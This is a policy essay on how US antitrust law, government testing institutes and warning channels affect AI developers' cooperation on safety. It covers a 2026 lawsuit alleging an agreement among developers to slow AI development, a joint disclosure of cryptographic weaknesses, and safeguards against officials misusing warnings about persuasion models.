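American competition law lets a company delay a product on its own but restricts agreements between rivals to delay one. On 18 September 2026, four subscribers to ChatGPT, Claude, Grok and Gemini sued OpenAI, Anthropic, SpaceXAI and Google in a federal court in California, on behalf of a proposed nationwide class of paying users. They claimed that the companies had agreed to slow AI development and that this would make subscriptions less valuable (Huamani, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*).

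The plaintiffs say the companies coordinated largely on 12 September, when Amodei published his essay and Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind publicly supported it. They also cite the employees' July petition. They don't object to each company slowing down by itself, or to the companies asking the government for regulation or an antitrust exemption.

To win, the subscribers will have to prove that an agreement existed and that it harmed competition. Courts usually want more evidence of an agreement than similar public statements. But a defence based purely on safety could fail. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), engineers had banned competitive bidding because they thought low prices would lead to dangerous buildings. The Supreme Court rejected the argument that competition itself was dangerous.

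Amodei had foreseen the problem, and his essay asked the government to "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations", though officials wouldn't have to take part in the conversations. Altman welcomed the idea of federal safety requirements but said OpenAI didn't need to wait for an exemption or a law to start work. A few days later, OpenAI said it was working on safety measures with Anthropic and Google DeepMind, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI Says It's Working With Anthropic, Google on AI Safety* (2026).

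Amodei and Altman may both be right, because some forms of cooperation are much riskier than others. The table gives a rough judgement of four agreements that could apply to influence operations.

| What developers might agree to do | Risk under US competition law | How a rival could check |
|---|---|---|
| Exchange evidence about banned operators | Low, if each company decides for itself whom to ban | Ask operators' other targets and platforms what they received |
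| Run the same persuasion test and publish the results | Low | Have an outside laboratory repeat the test |
| Put a visible watermark on every image | Moderate, because some customers would prefer images without one | Make an image and look at it |
| Hold back voice cloning until after an election | High, because it limits what customers can buy | Watch for a launch |

Although a joint delay is easier to check than the other agreements, it is the hardest to defend in court. Developers could lower the legal risk by asking an independent body to set a standard that each company is free to reject, but this would make the standard less binding.

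### Waiver or guidance

In November the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) asked a panel of competition experts whether companies that agree to slow or coordinate releases for safety need special protection. Most opposed a formal exemption but thought guidance from the antitrust agencies would help. Several suggested a business review letter, in which the Justice Department tells companies whether it expects to challenge a plan they have described. One expert warned that industries have often used safety as a cover for anticompetitive standards. Another argued that regulators should not weigh safety benefits against lost competition, since that would invite companies to use every other social goal as a justification. At least one was willing to consider an exemption.

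The Chamber is a business lobby that chose the panel itself and did not publish a count of the answers. Still, few people in Washington seem ready to grant a waiver. Huamani reported that Republican Senator Josh Hawley told a hearing there was "no world" in which he would agree to one. Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield* reported that Federal Trade Commission chair Andrew Ferguson doubted the sincerity of companies that asked for both safety rules and exemptions. Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reported that the Trump administration later used that term for the request. Hanley and Rao (2026) called it a ruse in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*. Gold (2026) reported in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* that senators had nevertheless tried to put a narrow exemption into the annual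 defence bill.

Antitrust guidance looks more likely than a waiver and better suited to work on propaganda. According to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *The Prompt* (2026), the Justice Department and the FTC were already updating their 2000 guidelines on collaboration between competitors. The Mercatus Center, a free-market research centre, asked the agencies to cover safety testing and some kinds of information sharing. A 2014 statement by the two agencies is a good precedent. It said that properly designed exchanges about cyber threats were unlikely to break competition law. A similar statement about influence operations would remove one excuse for not sharing information. Miller, in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, thinks companies already have more room for joint safety work than the debate over a waiver suggests.

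### What government institutes test

Governments can bring developers into a common effort without requiring them to reach an agreement with one another. The American and British AI institutes test some models before release, with the developers' consent. In late 2024 they jointly tested OpenAI's o1 and a new version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Their published results covered biology, cyberattacks and software development for both models, as well as Claude's safeguards, but did not cover persuasion.

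In June 2025 the US Commerce Department renamed its AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation and told it to concentrate on demonstrable risks such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons. The department also asked the Center to look for foreign influence in adversaries' models. The Center later tested how often DeepSeek's models repeated misleading Chinese government narratives. This test is useful for learning what a Chinese chatbot tells its users, but it doesn't measure how much an American model would help a propagandist.

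Britain's AI Security Institute has more relevant experience, because its researchers helped run Hackenburg and colleagues' persuasion experiments. It could adapt the method to test unreleased models. Google's experiment on Gemini 3 Pro needed only 610 people, so cost is unlikely to be the main obstacle.

### Whom companies can warn

The United States closed or cut most of the offices that dealt with foreign influence in 2025:

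- In February, Attorney General Pam Bondi disbanded the FBI's Foreign Influence Task Force, which had shared intelligence with technology companies.
- The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency put staff who worked on election disinformation on leave, and stopped funding a centre that passed warnings to state and local election offices.
- In April, Secretary of State Marco Rubio closed the State Department's office for countering foreign information manipulation.
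- In August, Tulsi Gabbard, then director of national intelligence, announced that she would dissolve the Foreign Malign Influence Center and move its remaining functions elsewhere. The Center had coordinated the intelligence agencies' work on the subject.

Rubio said the office his department closed had helped censor Americans, and Bondi wanted to free resources and prevent abuses of prosecutors' power. The concern about censorship should be addressed, because officials who warn a platform about foreign propaganda may end up suppressing Americans who happen to agree with it. But the closures left companies without an obvious office to contact. A developer that finds a foreign operation can still approach the FBI, the intelligence director's staff, state election officials or the campaign under attack, though it has to work out which of them will act.

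### The cryptography disclosure

Anthropic and OpenAI showed in December 2026 how a warning to the government can work. While testing unreleased models, they had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. In a joint statement that Anthropic (2026) published on 5 December, they said they had promptly told the US government and consulted it about what to disclose and when. They restricted access to the findings, withheld their methods and began adding safeguards to stop their models from helping with new attacks.

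The public part went less smoothly. *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) describes a week of confusing announcements. On 2 December the National Security Agency, backed by eight technology companies, urged an immediate change to newer encryption. The same day, the agency and two other government bodies said there was no "immediate and widespread threat". Cryptocurrencies fell sharply before the companies and the administration coordinated their statements.

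A similar channel could work for an influence capability if somebody can fix the weakness it exploits. Suppose a developer finds that its unreleased voice model can fool the telephone checks that election offices use to confirm instructions. The developer could warn the offices, give them three months to adopt a code word or a second check, and then release the model. Platforms could also use advance notice that a new agent can pass the tests they use to check that users are real.

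General persuasiveness is harder to address than a weak encryption method, which engineers can replace with a stronger one. As the Electronic Frontier Foundation pointed out about GPT-2, there is no similar fix for voters' susceptibility to persuasion. Officials would also have to judge from an experiment whether a persuasive model was dangerous, whereas cryptographers can confirm a flaw by checking the mathematics. A private warning would still give officials time to repeat the experiment and prepare the public.

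Secrecy would also do more harm with influence capabilities than with encryption. The companies could withhold their methods of attack because people can move to safer encryption without knowing them, but voters can't guard against convincing imitations if they don't know these are possible. A channel for influence capabilities would therefore need a deadline for telling the public, perhaps 90 days, which officials could extend only by giving reasons to an independent reviewer.

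### When the government is an interested party

The office that receives the warning may want the tool for itself. Reuters reported in 2024 that the US military had used fake social media accounts during the pandemic to disparage China's Covid vaccine in the Philippines. In a procurement document the same year, American special forces asked for technology to create convincing online personas. An intelligence agency that learns of a powerful new persuasion model could advise the developer not to release it to the public while asking for access itself.

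Officials could also use their channel with developers to favour some speakers. They might treat fakes that hurt the president's party as urgent and ignore those that hurt its opponents, or press a developer to ban lawful critics as suspected foreign agents. The Supreme Court held in *NRA v. Vullo* (2024) that officials may not coerce private companies into punishing speech the officials dislike. But a company that wants government contracts, or early approval for its next model, may comply without being threatened.

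Developers could guard against this by sending the same written warning to several recipients at once, including members of both parties on the congressional intelligence committees and election officials in the states concerned. They would describe what the model can do without taking a position on which opinions people should be allowed to express. A separate agreement could require officials to put any request for a ban in writing and let the developer publish it later.

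Warnings also need to reach other countries whose voters could be targeted. If an American developer finds that its model can imitate Brazilian politicians almost perfectly and tells only the US government, Brazil's electoral court may not learn of the capability until a fake recording circulates.
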